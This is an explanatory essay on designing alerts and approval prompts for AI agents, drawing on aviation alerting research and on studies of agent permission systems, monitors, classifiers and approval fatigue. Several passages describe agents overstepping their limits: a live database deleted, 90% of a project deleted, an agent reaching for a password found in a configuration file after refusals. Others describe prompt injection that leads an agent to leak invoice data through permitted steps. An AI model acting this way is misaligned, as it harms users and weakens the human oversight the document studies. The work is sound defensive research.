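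Fixed rules are the easiest way to assign a tier. A developer writes a list of rules, such as "any command to delete a whole folder is a warning", and the software applies them the same way every time. Text planted in an email can't override them. But a rule matches the form of an action and ignores its purpose. It will stop the agent from clearing out its own scratch folder, and it will let through a harmful command that nobody thought to list. Having a language model write the rules is only a partial remedy. According to Wang and colleagues, one system that did so produced about 71% of the rules it needed.

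A sandbox sets a fixed rule about where an agent can act. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in its coding tool by 84%, but the boundary has to be in the right place. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that gave it write access to production systems during a development task. Even a correct boundary wouldn't have protected the overwritten invoices, since they were in the folder the user had asked the agent to tidy.

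A separate model can take more into account by reading the proposed action alongside the user's request and estimating the risk. In controlled experiments, a research system called RTBAS, which asks for approval only when it rates the risk as high, stopped every targeted attack while reducing useful work by 2%. Another system, AutoPermissions, predicted whether users would approve a request with 85% accuracy. That is impressive for a prediction, but being wrong about one time in seven is worrying in a safeguard. Even a correct prediction may be unsafe, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

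Wang and colleagues are sceptical of relying on such a model alone. Text that an attacker plants to mislead the agent may also mislead the judge, and judges trained for one kind of material are much less accurate on others. The judge also lacks some of the information it needs. If the user never mentioned that a client is in a legal dispute, even a better model would have no basis for holding the email.

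According to the survey, products don't do this kind of risk screening, although the distinction isn't clear-cut. Cursor says it prompts the user when it estimates that an action is high-risk, and OpenAI's Codex comes close by asking only when an action would go outside its sandbox.

The agent could also classify its own events. It has the fullest record of what it is doing and why, and Microsoft's framework for building agents already lets a developer have the agent call for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. This should work when the agent is unsure, for example about which of two customers called Martin the user meant. It fails when the agent is confident but wrong. The agent that chased a customer who had already paid had no doubts to report, and an agent that has followed an attacker's instructions may classify its next step as routine.

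Since these methods fail in different ways, a designer can combine them. Fixed rules would set a minimum tier for the few actions that are nearly always serious, and a model or the agent itself could raise the tier but never lower it. This would reduce the damage a misled model could do, but it would also produce more alerts, because each extra check can only add alerts.

### When every step is permitted

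All of this assumes that the harm is visible in the event being classified. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where it isn't. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the outside auditor summary totals only. One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent obeys them by copying raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name doesn't suggest sensitive data. A rule, a model or a person checking only that request would find nothing wrong with it.

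They call this a cumulative violation. Sorting actions one at a time can catch only what they call local violations, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, which are clear from the request itself.

The proposed remedy is a monitor that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account of it. The monitor tracks the ancestry of every file. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied none of the content. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's original restriction. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the history is missing, "unknown".

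The Cumulative Consent Ledger, the approval screen built on this monitor, shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file, tool and recipient. A short statement above the buttons notes that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The user can open the records behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user decides whether it is one.

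To test it, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restriction.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
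| Exact action | The above, with the full details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The above, with the user's restriction and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People with the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the further gain from organising those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the true effect could be zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, which is the problem the ledger is meant to solve, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

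Catching malicious requests would probably be harder in real use. The volunteers spent about twenty minutes only reviewing requests, and half of those were malicious. A user who sees one bad request in several hundred has less reason to be suspicious. The better screens also took roughly twice as long per decision as the conventional prompt, and volunteers reported a much higher workload with them. Thirty prompts at the ledger's pace would take more than fifteen minutes.

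The monitor did rather well without people, flagging 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, including 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. When Hossain and colleagues used it to block actions, the number of runs that had an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer harmless jobs out of 120 as a result. Both agents ran on small, older models, the attacks were scripted, and the monitor had a complete record of events. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations.

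One version of the monitor had no access to the user's restriction and could only flag sensitive actions in general. It caught 30 of the 80 cumulative violations and flagged three times as many harmless actions as the full monitor. A table that assigns events to the same tiers for every user has the same weakness. Sending a spreadsheet to an auditor can be routine for one user and a breach for another, depending on what each asked for.

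The monitor also makes an agent's alerts somewhat more like those in a cockpit. Most approval prompts describe an action and leave the user to work out the condition. The monitor can report the condition itself, such as "This file contains data you said not to send," and software can then assign it an urgency tier.

The "unknown" result also needs a tier, and a caution is usually enough because the action is on hold. Hossain and colleagues blocked unknown cases along with violations in their tests, but they suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with a clear statement of what is missing. Boeing similarly added an alert for airspeed sensors that disagree.

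### Colour labels for reversibility

A simpler option is to label each action by how easily someone could undo it, rather than by urgency. Green means easily reversible, yellow means reversible with some effort, and red means irreversible. The labels are easy to understand, and a developer can assign many of them in advance because reversibility depends less on the user's intentions than urgency does.

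The colours conflict with their use in aviation, which reserves red and amber almost entirely for alerts and keeps green for normal conditions. Irreversible actions are often normal. Sending an email is usually irreversible, so an agent that sends fourteen correct invoice reminders would show fourteen red labels, and its user would soon associate red with routine emails. Green labels could also hide mistakes. If an agent edits the wrong folder in a system with version history, the edit is reversible, and a green label would suggest that all is well.

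Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest marking alert levels on controllers' displays with both colour and shape, partly because sunlight in a control tower and oblique viewing angles distort colours. They use a red square for the top priority, followed by a yellow triangle, an orange inverted triangle, and a cyan diamond for advisories. Their choice of shapes is debatable, since they also cite a study in which people rated the triangle as the most hazardous shape. But adding a second cue to colour is a good idea for agents too, because some users can't tell red from green.

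Reversibility still matters because it helps determine how long the user has to act. If an agent moves files to a bin that empties at midnight, the user has until then to restore them, and the alert can become more urgent as midnight approaches. If an action is permanent, the user can only stop it before it runs, which is a reason to hold it for confirmation. The prompt can include the words "cannot be undone" in ordinary black text, leaving red for events that need an immediate response.

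## False alarms and the number of alerts a person can use

An alert can have the right tier, clear text and a suitable sound, and still be a false alarm. If false alarms happen often enough, people stop taking that kind of alert seriously. This can easily happen with agents, because almost everything an agent does is harmless.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in a month and four of them are harmful. A detector checks every action and alerts the user to 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it would send about 103 alerts that month, and about 100 of them would be false alarms.

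Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions, four of them harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 3.6 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 3.5% of the roughly 103 alerts the user gets are for real problems.

If p is the share of actions that are harmful, h the share of harmful actions the detector catches, and f the share of harmless actions it flags by mistake, then:

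share of alerts that are true = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

A false alarm in this formula is any alert about a harmless action, so f covers both false alerts and nuisance alerts.

Catching more of the harmful actions hardly raises the share of alerts that are true, which would be only 3.9% even if the detector caught all four. Cutting f from 5% to 0.5% raises the share to about 27%, with 14 alerts in the month. For half the alerts to be true, the detector could flag only about one harmless action in 550.

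The other option is to raise p by checking fewer actions. If 1,800 of the actions only read files and can do no damage, the software can skip them, and the same 5% detector again produces about 27% true alerts. In practice f would probably rise a little, since the remaining actions are the ones that look risky.

The number of alerts matters because each one takes time to review. Volunteers who tested Hossain and colleagues' ledger screen needed a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, 103 alerts take nearly an hour and 14 take under eight minutes. Asking about all 2,000 actions with a conventional prompt, at 16 seconds each, would take about nine hours.

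Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured rates for the formula. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most of its approval prompts with a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block each action. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders the actions the first one flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, and misses on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping. The table applies those rates to the month with four harmful actions.

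| Detector | Harmful actions caught (h) | Harmless actions flagged (f) | Alerts in the month | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 103 | 3.5% |
| The same with fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.5% | 14 | 27% |
| Claude Code, first stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 173 | 2.2% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 11 | 29% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but raises the share of harmful actions the classifier misses from 6.6% to 17%. Most detectors face a similar tradeoff. The miss rates come from only 52 cases, and the rate of four harmful actions in 2,000 is an assumption, so the last column is a rough estimate.

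### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

A detector may be worth keeping even when few of its alerts are true. Twenty-eight false alarms may be acceptable to prevent one database from being deleted, provided that the user still reads the twenty-ninth alert.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alerting system gives an alert, from reliance, which is relaxing when it doesn't. Pilots comply when they reach for the checklist after a caution sounds, and rely on the system when they stop watching the hydraulic gauge because they expect a caution to sound if something is wrong.

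In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students kept a moving target under control while monitoring a simulated system with the help of imperfect automation. False alarms reduced compliance, as one might expect, but they also reduced reliance, and they hurt overall performance more than missed hazards did. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

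This may be because people notice every false alarm but notice a miss only if they happen to be checking. Someone who has seen many false alarms may also doubt that silence means nothing is wrong. The students worked at a screen in a laboratory, though, with nothing at stake and automation that failed often.

It isn't all bad for a pilot to rely somewhat less on alerts, since the job includes watching the instruments anyway. But a user who goes to lunch while an agent works is relying on the alerts completely, even if they don't trust the detector. If false alarms make that user check the log every ten minutes, the agent has lost much of its purpose.

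Poor compliance is also more dangerous with an approval prompt, because the quickest way to dismiss it is usually to approve the action.

### The cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore true alerts, or respond to them late, after too many false ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it outside the laboratory in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*. They analysed recorded aircraft tracks around 495 alerts at American control centres that handle traffic between airports. The alerts warned that aircraft were predicted to come too close together. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate varied from 28% to 58%.

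Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the false alarms were not causing a cry-wolf effect and that the alert's logic needed no substantial change.

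This is good evidence that false alarms need not make experts careless, even when they complain about them, as the former controllers interviewed by Ruskin and colleagues did. It is weaker evidence that users of agents would stay careful. Controllers can tell from the radar picture within seconds whether an alert is true, while an agent's user often knows nothing about the action except what is in the prompt. Also, more than half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with 3.5% in the first example above. The study compared existing centres, so other differences between them could have hidden a modest effect.

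### What the FAA requires

The FAA warns in its guidance that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload, reduce their confidence in the system and may lead them to ignore a real alert. The binding rule, section 25.1322(d), requires designers to minimise these effects, but neither the rule nor the guidance sets a maximum rate for such alerts.

The alerting system must first prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. It must also remove an alert once the condition that triggered it has ended. The crew must be able to silence the attention-getting signal for a warning or caution, usually by pressing the master light, unless the alert has to be continuous.

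If a failure in the alerting system produces a light or sound that won't stop and interferes with flying the aircraft, the crew must have a different control to suppress it. This control must not be so easy to reach that somebody could operate it by accident or by "habitual, reflexive action". Pulling a circuit breaker is not acceptable as the main method. The FAA also expects manufacturers to check for nuisance alerts during certification and to evaluate alerts in combination, in representative conditions, with pilots of varied backgrounds.

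Wang and colleagues found an "always allow" button in many agent products. It often sits beside the ordinary approve button, where a tired user is most likely to click it by reflex. A design closer to the FAA's rule would put permanent permissions on a separate settings page and display a visible sign while they are in force.

### Grading alerts by certainty

An alert's tier shows how soon the user should respond, but not how likely the alert is to be true. A likelihood alarm indicates that likelihood by adding at least one level between silence and a full alarm, such as "possible" below "probable".

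Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants did a tracking task while judging from a display of four numbers whether a signal was present. A simulated monitoring system indicated the likelihood of a signal by colour or synthetic speech. The graded alarms could improve how people divided their attention between the two tasks, and they didn't necessarily add to the mental load.

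Later trials have had mixed results. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded alarms with ordinary on-or-off ones. People trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more and did better at both tasks. Being able to check the underlying data helped participants handle alerts better with either system, but it hurt performance on the other task only for those with the on-or-off alarm. Presumably the grading helped participants choose which alerts to check.

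In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots watch for conflicting traffic while doing a task similar to flying. An alert with three levels was no better than one with two. As false alerts became more frequent, the pilots complied with alerts less but did better on the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms are justified because missing a real conflict is so serious.

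The value of an extra alert level depends on how much people learn from it. Claude Code's two stages could in principle provide a likelihood alarm, with "probable" for actions that both stages flag and "possible" for those that only the first stage flags. In the month with four harmful actions, about 29% of the "probable" alerts would be true, but only about 0.26% of the roughly 162 "possible" alerts would be. That is barely higher than the 0.2% chance that an action picked at random is harmful. The user would learn almost nothing from the "possible" alerts, so they belong in the log.

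An alert can also be urgent even when it is uncertain. If a detector gives a 30% probability that an agent has published an access key, the user still has only minutes to act, so the alert should probably remain a warning, with the word "possible" in its text. A lower tier would mislead the user about how much time they have.

### How people answer an agent's prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. The figure people most often cite for it is the approval rate, which Anthropic put at 93% for Claude Code in its article on how auto mode works and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

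Neither figure proves much by itself. If four actions in 2,000 are harmful, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.8% of the 2,000. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and takes this contrast as a sign that they review plans more carefully. That may well be true, but a plan also gives the user far more to disagree with than a command to list some files.

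A controlled test in the same article is much stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 people as paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

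The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers were already letting through about five in six dangerous commands near the start, and fatigue within the session can't explain most of those failures. They may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts, not understood the commands, or not cared much about a test environment that held none of their own work.

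Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published the figures to support making auto mode the default. It also does not report whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

People without a software background did somewhat better in an experiment reported in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the actions that went too far.

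Participants also seem to have read the prompts. Thirty of 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that seems helpful, while only seven allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, so people made mistakes less often than the 40.3% figure suggests.

Yan's results also don't support the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. A second group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Selection may explain part of the difference in approval rates between the groups, because participants who had banned a type of action never saw prompts for it, so more permissive participants answered those prompts. Eighteen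 prompts may also be too few to tire anyone.

Longer records exist for reviews of pull requests, the bundles of code changes that a programmer or agent submits for approval. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers' approval rate rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for work by the agent Copilot and by 3.8 points for Devin. Of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. The reviewers' comments suggest habituation more than well-founded trust, although better agents would also earn more approvals. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and inspecting long unbroken runs of approvals.

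### What programmers report about their own habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
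| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Looks more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Looks more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The participants volunteered and described their own behaviour, so the results probably understate the problem. Salerno and colleagues say this about the share who became less careful. Still, the last two rows suggest that many programmers save their attention for certain prompts rather than ignoring them all. This works only if the prompt makes it obvious that an action deletes something.

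The interviews help explain why people stop paying attention to requests. One participant complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said there was no way to get through all the requests. This person had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests were so similar.

Salerno and colleagues conclude from this that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because someone who has approved the same kind of request twenty times may have been tired or in a hurry. This is a problem for systems that learn from past approvals which actions to allow.

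Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either run it with permission checks off or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Users turn the checks off even though the option for doing so has "dangerously" in its name. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more freedom.

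*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described ways that harm could happen. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some cases fell into both groups.

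An uninformative prompt can look ordinary. The command "python3 setup.py" is routine in many projects, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Reading the command more carefully would tell the user little about that code.

The counts can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble. Users who turned prompts off may also have had reasons other than fatigue. One user disabled delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also found problems with user review in fewer reports than failures in the surrounding software (218) or errors by the model (168).

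### A simulation in which asking more often lowers safety

If each prompt uses up some attention, more prompts may make an agent less safe past some point. Turan (2026) explores this with a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

It uses 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Fixed rules or a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer, so lowering the threshold means asking more often. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is:

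reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. With a high threshold, the software runs them without asking. With a low one, harmless actions fill the queue, and the reviewer is worn out by the time a dangerous one arrives. The safest setting lies in between:

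| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed. The simulation used the formula above in place of human reviewers. As Turan says, if each extra review lowers reliability, it follows from the model that reviewing everything is not optimal. The curve also leaves out rest, so the reviewer never recovers.

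In a separate part of the paper, Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The three agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious persona labeled 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. These personas stood in for human judges and were not used in the fatigue curve. The simulation relies on Turan's own labels, which class 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, a far higher share than an ordinary user would meet.

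The simulation is best read as a clearly stated hypothesis. Anthropic's tester figures come closest to a real curve, and they are much lower. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, while the testers caught about 17% early on and 5% later. If real reviewers are like those testers, finding the ideal number of prompts matters less than it does in the model, because even a fresh reviewer is a weak safeguard. Making each prompt easier to judge would probably help more.

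### Sending fewer questions to the user

No well-supported figure exists for how many alerts a person can handle in a day, but a designer can estimate a limit from the time a user is willing to spend. At 33 seconds per decision, ten minutes a day allows about 18 decisions, so the false-alarm rate has to be low enough to keep the total number of alerts within that limit.

When Yan's participants wrote rules in advance, they put off most of the decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The group saw fewer prompts but did not reliably save time over the 18 actions once the time spent writing rules was included.

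Auto mode instead lets the agent deal with most false alarms. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A wrong block therefore usually makes the agent retry without interrupting the user, so a low share of true alerts is much easier to tolerate.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

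Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS is a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's files until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effect of each command and undo its own mistakes. YoloFS interrupts the user mainly for access to sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

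That decision is itself an approval prompt, possibly a very long one. Someone who returns to 200 changed files at the end of the day may accept them all without looking. The tests showed that the damage could still be undone at that point, but not that a tired person would find it.

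## Keeping the display quiet when all is normal

Even with few false alarms, an agent's screen can fill up with items that aren't alerts, such as a green tick for every finished step or a line confirming that the connection works. A cockpit could fill up the same way, because dozens of pumps, valves and heaters are running normally at any moment. Airbus and other manufacturers avoid this with a rule called the dark cockpit, under which indicator lights stay off while systems are normal and correctly set.

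### Reading an Airbus overhead panel

The overhead panel, on the ceiling between the pilots, holds the controls for fire protection, hydraulics, fuel, electrics and air conditioning. Most are pushbuttons with captions that light up from behind. Airbus (2017) explains in slides for a safety seminar that it places the systems one below another to make procedures easier and mistakes less likely.

An unlit button means that the switch is in its normal position and that the aircraft has detected no fault in the system behind it. Airbus's shorthand for the whole panel is "No White Lights", meaning that the systems are set and the aircraft is fit to fly. Each colour adds something to this:

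| Light | What it means |
|---|---|
| None | Normal setting, no detected fault |
| Green | The system is operating normally |
| Blue | The system is operating normally, and the crew are using it temporarily |
| White | The switch is not in its normal position, for example because somebody has turned the system off |
| Amber | A fault that does not call for immediate action |
| Red | A failure that does |

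According to AviationHunt's *Airbus A320 Cockpit*, green lights and sometimes blue ones come on in normal operation, so the panel is not literally dark.

White is the cockpit light colour most worth copying in agent interfaces. It can come on when nothing has broken, because a pilot who turns off a pump has taken the aircraft out of its normal state and might forget having done so. Many agent settings carry the same risk. A user may have turned off a check for one awkward job last week and forgotten to turn it back on.

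SmartCockpit's *A330 A340 Overhead Pushbuttons* describes a button for the heater in one of the cargo holds. With the button in its normal position, a fan blows air over a heating element whenever the hold is too cold and its door is closed. An amber FAULT caption and a message on the central display appear if the heater, temperature sensor or ventilation fails, the door is not fully closed, or the duct gets hotter than 88°C. After an overheat, the caption goes out only when the duct has cooled below 70°C and the crew have selected OFF. The gap between the two temperatures stops the light from flickering when the duct stays close to 88°C.

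While the button is unlit, the pilot can't tell whether the heater is running or idle. She doesn't need to know, because none of her decisions depend on it.

Before a flight, the crew checks this panel by looking for lights that should not be on, so they don't have to remember the correct position of every switch. In flight, the button for a faulty system lights up along with the master light and the central display, so the pilots can quickly find the right control.

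### What stays lit

The main instrument panel in front of the pilots stays lit throughout the flight. Airbus divides the panel's contents by task. One screen shows what the pilots need to fly the aircraft, including speed, altitude and attitude, and another shows where the aircraft is going. The central display shows engine readings even when the engines are working normally.

The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the flying screen, shows what the autopilot and automatic thrust are doing, such as climbing to a selected altitude or holding it. A change of mode is usually normal, so it is not an alert. Airbus nevertheless makes understanding the strip one of its four "golden rules" for pilots, who must monitor, announce and confirm what it shows. They can also compare the thrust the automation commands with the thrust the engines produce, and see whether the speed is rising or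 falling.

Some of this information changes with the stage of the flight. The central display shows the doors before engine start, the engines while they start, and the wheels afterwards. Airbus calls this the "need to see" concept.

The dark cockpit removes lights that would only show that a system is normal, but it keeps the instruments that show the state of the flight. An agent interface can likewise omit green ticks, but the user should always be able to see what the agent is trying to do, what it is doing now and what it is about to access or change. An interface that stayed blank until something went wrong would copy the overhead panel but leave out the equivalent of the flight instruments.

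### The case for a dark panel

The main argument for a dark panel is that a new light stands out on it. One amber light among forty dark buttons is obvious, but if forty lights are normally on and one goes out, a pilot has to look at each of them to find it. This makes a dark panel quicker to scan. It also leaves pilots more attention for flying, because they don't have to keep confirming that each system is working.

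The rule also keeps designers disciplined, because a light that is on during every normal flight counts as a flaw that someone must justify or remove. Software teams have no such habit, and each status message seems harmless to the person who adds it.

The case for a dark screen rests more on practical reasoning than on experiments, and it depends on someone looking at the screen. A user who has gone to lunch benefits only when he returns, because he can find the two held emails without searching through three hundred ticks. Under the same rule, his phone gets no hourly messages that everything is going well.

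### Automation that hides a growing problem

Cognitive scientist Donald Norman gave the best-known reason to distrust a quiet cockpit in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), where he argues that automation causes trouble when it handles a developing problem without giving the crew feedback. One of his examples is the China Airlines 747 that fell some 30,000 feet in 1985. Its outer right engine slowly lost power, and the autopilot corrected the resulting turn until it could correct no further. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled over and dived.

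A luckier crew was cruising at 35,000 feet in a three-engined aircraft, feeding all the engines from tank 2, when the second officer noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling. He went to the cabin to look at the wing and saw fuel streaming from it. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. The aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been gradually turning the wheel to keep the wings level as the fuel drained.

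All three crew members could have seen the wheel move, but the movement was a poor cue. In an informal simulator re-enactment that Norman took part in, the second officer also missed it, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

The dark cockpit rule would not have helped here, because the autopilot was working as designed and no light for it should have been on. Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The first officer would almost certainly have mentioned having to hold the wheel further and further to the right. The autopilot made the same corrections, but its designers gave it no way to report them because it could do its job without reporting.

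Norman criticises alarms that go off when a single reading crosses a threshold, and asks for feedback that is "informative, yet nonintrusive". He admits that nobody yet knew how to provide it. A competent programmer could write a check for excessive wheel movement, but the next problem would involve a different system and a different anomaly.

This objection is right about the autopilot, but a fairly good reply is that designers can alert the crew when the automation's effort becomes unusual. Airbus's principles partly do this by requiring a caution before or at the point where automation disconnects, and an indication when it can't do what the crew asked. A caution at disconnection would have come too late for the China Airlines crew, who needed one earlier.

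Agents routinely compensate for obstacles. If a website refuses a request, the agent tries another address, then another tool, then perhaps a password it found in a configuration file. Each attempt may be ordinary, and the task may succeed. Software outside the agent can count the refusals, retries and changes of method, and raise a caution when there are far more than usual for that kind of task. The agent can supplement this count by writing in plain English that it is having trouble getting in, which Norman's autopilot couldn't do.

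### When a supervisor should step in

The user of a dark display manages by exception, which means leaving a process alone until something unusual comes up. The idea is older than computers. In 1911 Frederick Taylor, the American engineer known for "scientific management", recommended that managers read only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the exceptions.

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods studied proposals to let aircraft choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only to resolve exceptional situations. No such system existed, so the researchers briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on its rules and had them resolve invented incidents together, including radio failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

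Stepping in early appealed to the controllers, but it was hard to justify because it reduced the traffic the airspace could handle, and hard to do with their workload. If they waited, they had to take over when the situation was already getting worse. Having a computer flag the exceptions did not solve this, because somebody still had to choose the threshold, and the flags typically came too early or too late.

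Part of the difficulty is deciding what an exception is. Dekker and Woods distinguish an exception from an anomaly, which is a deviation in the process. An exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge is not handling the process well, or soon won't be. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but if both crews have seen each other and are turning away, a supervisor has no reason to step in.

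A failed test is only an anomaly until the coding agent gives up or starts deleting the test. Judging whether the agent is handling the failure takes more context than detecting it, so an interface that alerts on every anomaly will interrupt the user too early, and one that waits for the task to fail will interrupt too late.

Early intervention has a much smaller downside with an agent, because an unnecessary pause often wastes only a few minutes. Pausing can't undo emails the agent has already sent, and it doesn't help a user who returns with no idea what he is looking at. Dekker and Woods describe operators of newly automated steel plants in the 1970s who could see little of what the automation was doing. The operators were unsure how their own actions would interfere with its corrections, and frequently left problems to escalate.

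Their article also notes that effective supervisors look for information about how the work is progressing instead of waiting for reports. This is a strong reason to keep the current state on display even when no alert is active, so that a curious or uneasy user can check it.

### Overseers who lose the ability to oversee

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", an objection that better thresholds would not answer. Besides the loss of skill and awareness that Sellen and Horvitz described in cockpits, they point to shortcuts people take when overseeing agents, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. A regular user may be less able to deal with a rare and serious problem than they were a year earlier.

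They also describe how this could feed back into how agents are trained. Developers treat people's approvals as a sign of success in training and evaluation. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer.

In an essay on self-driving cars, Norman restated his view that automation is most dangerous when it mostly works, because its supervisors learn to expect that it always will. A dark display could make this worse, since on most days it gives the user nothing to do.

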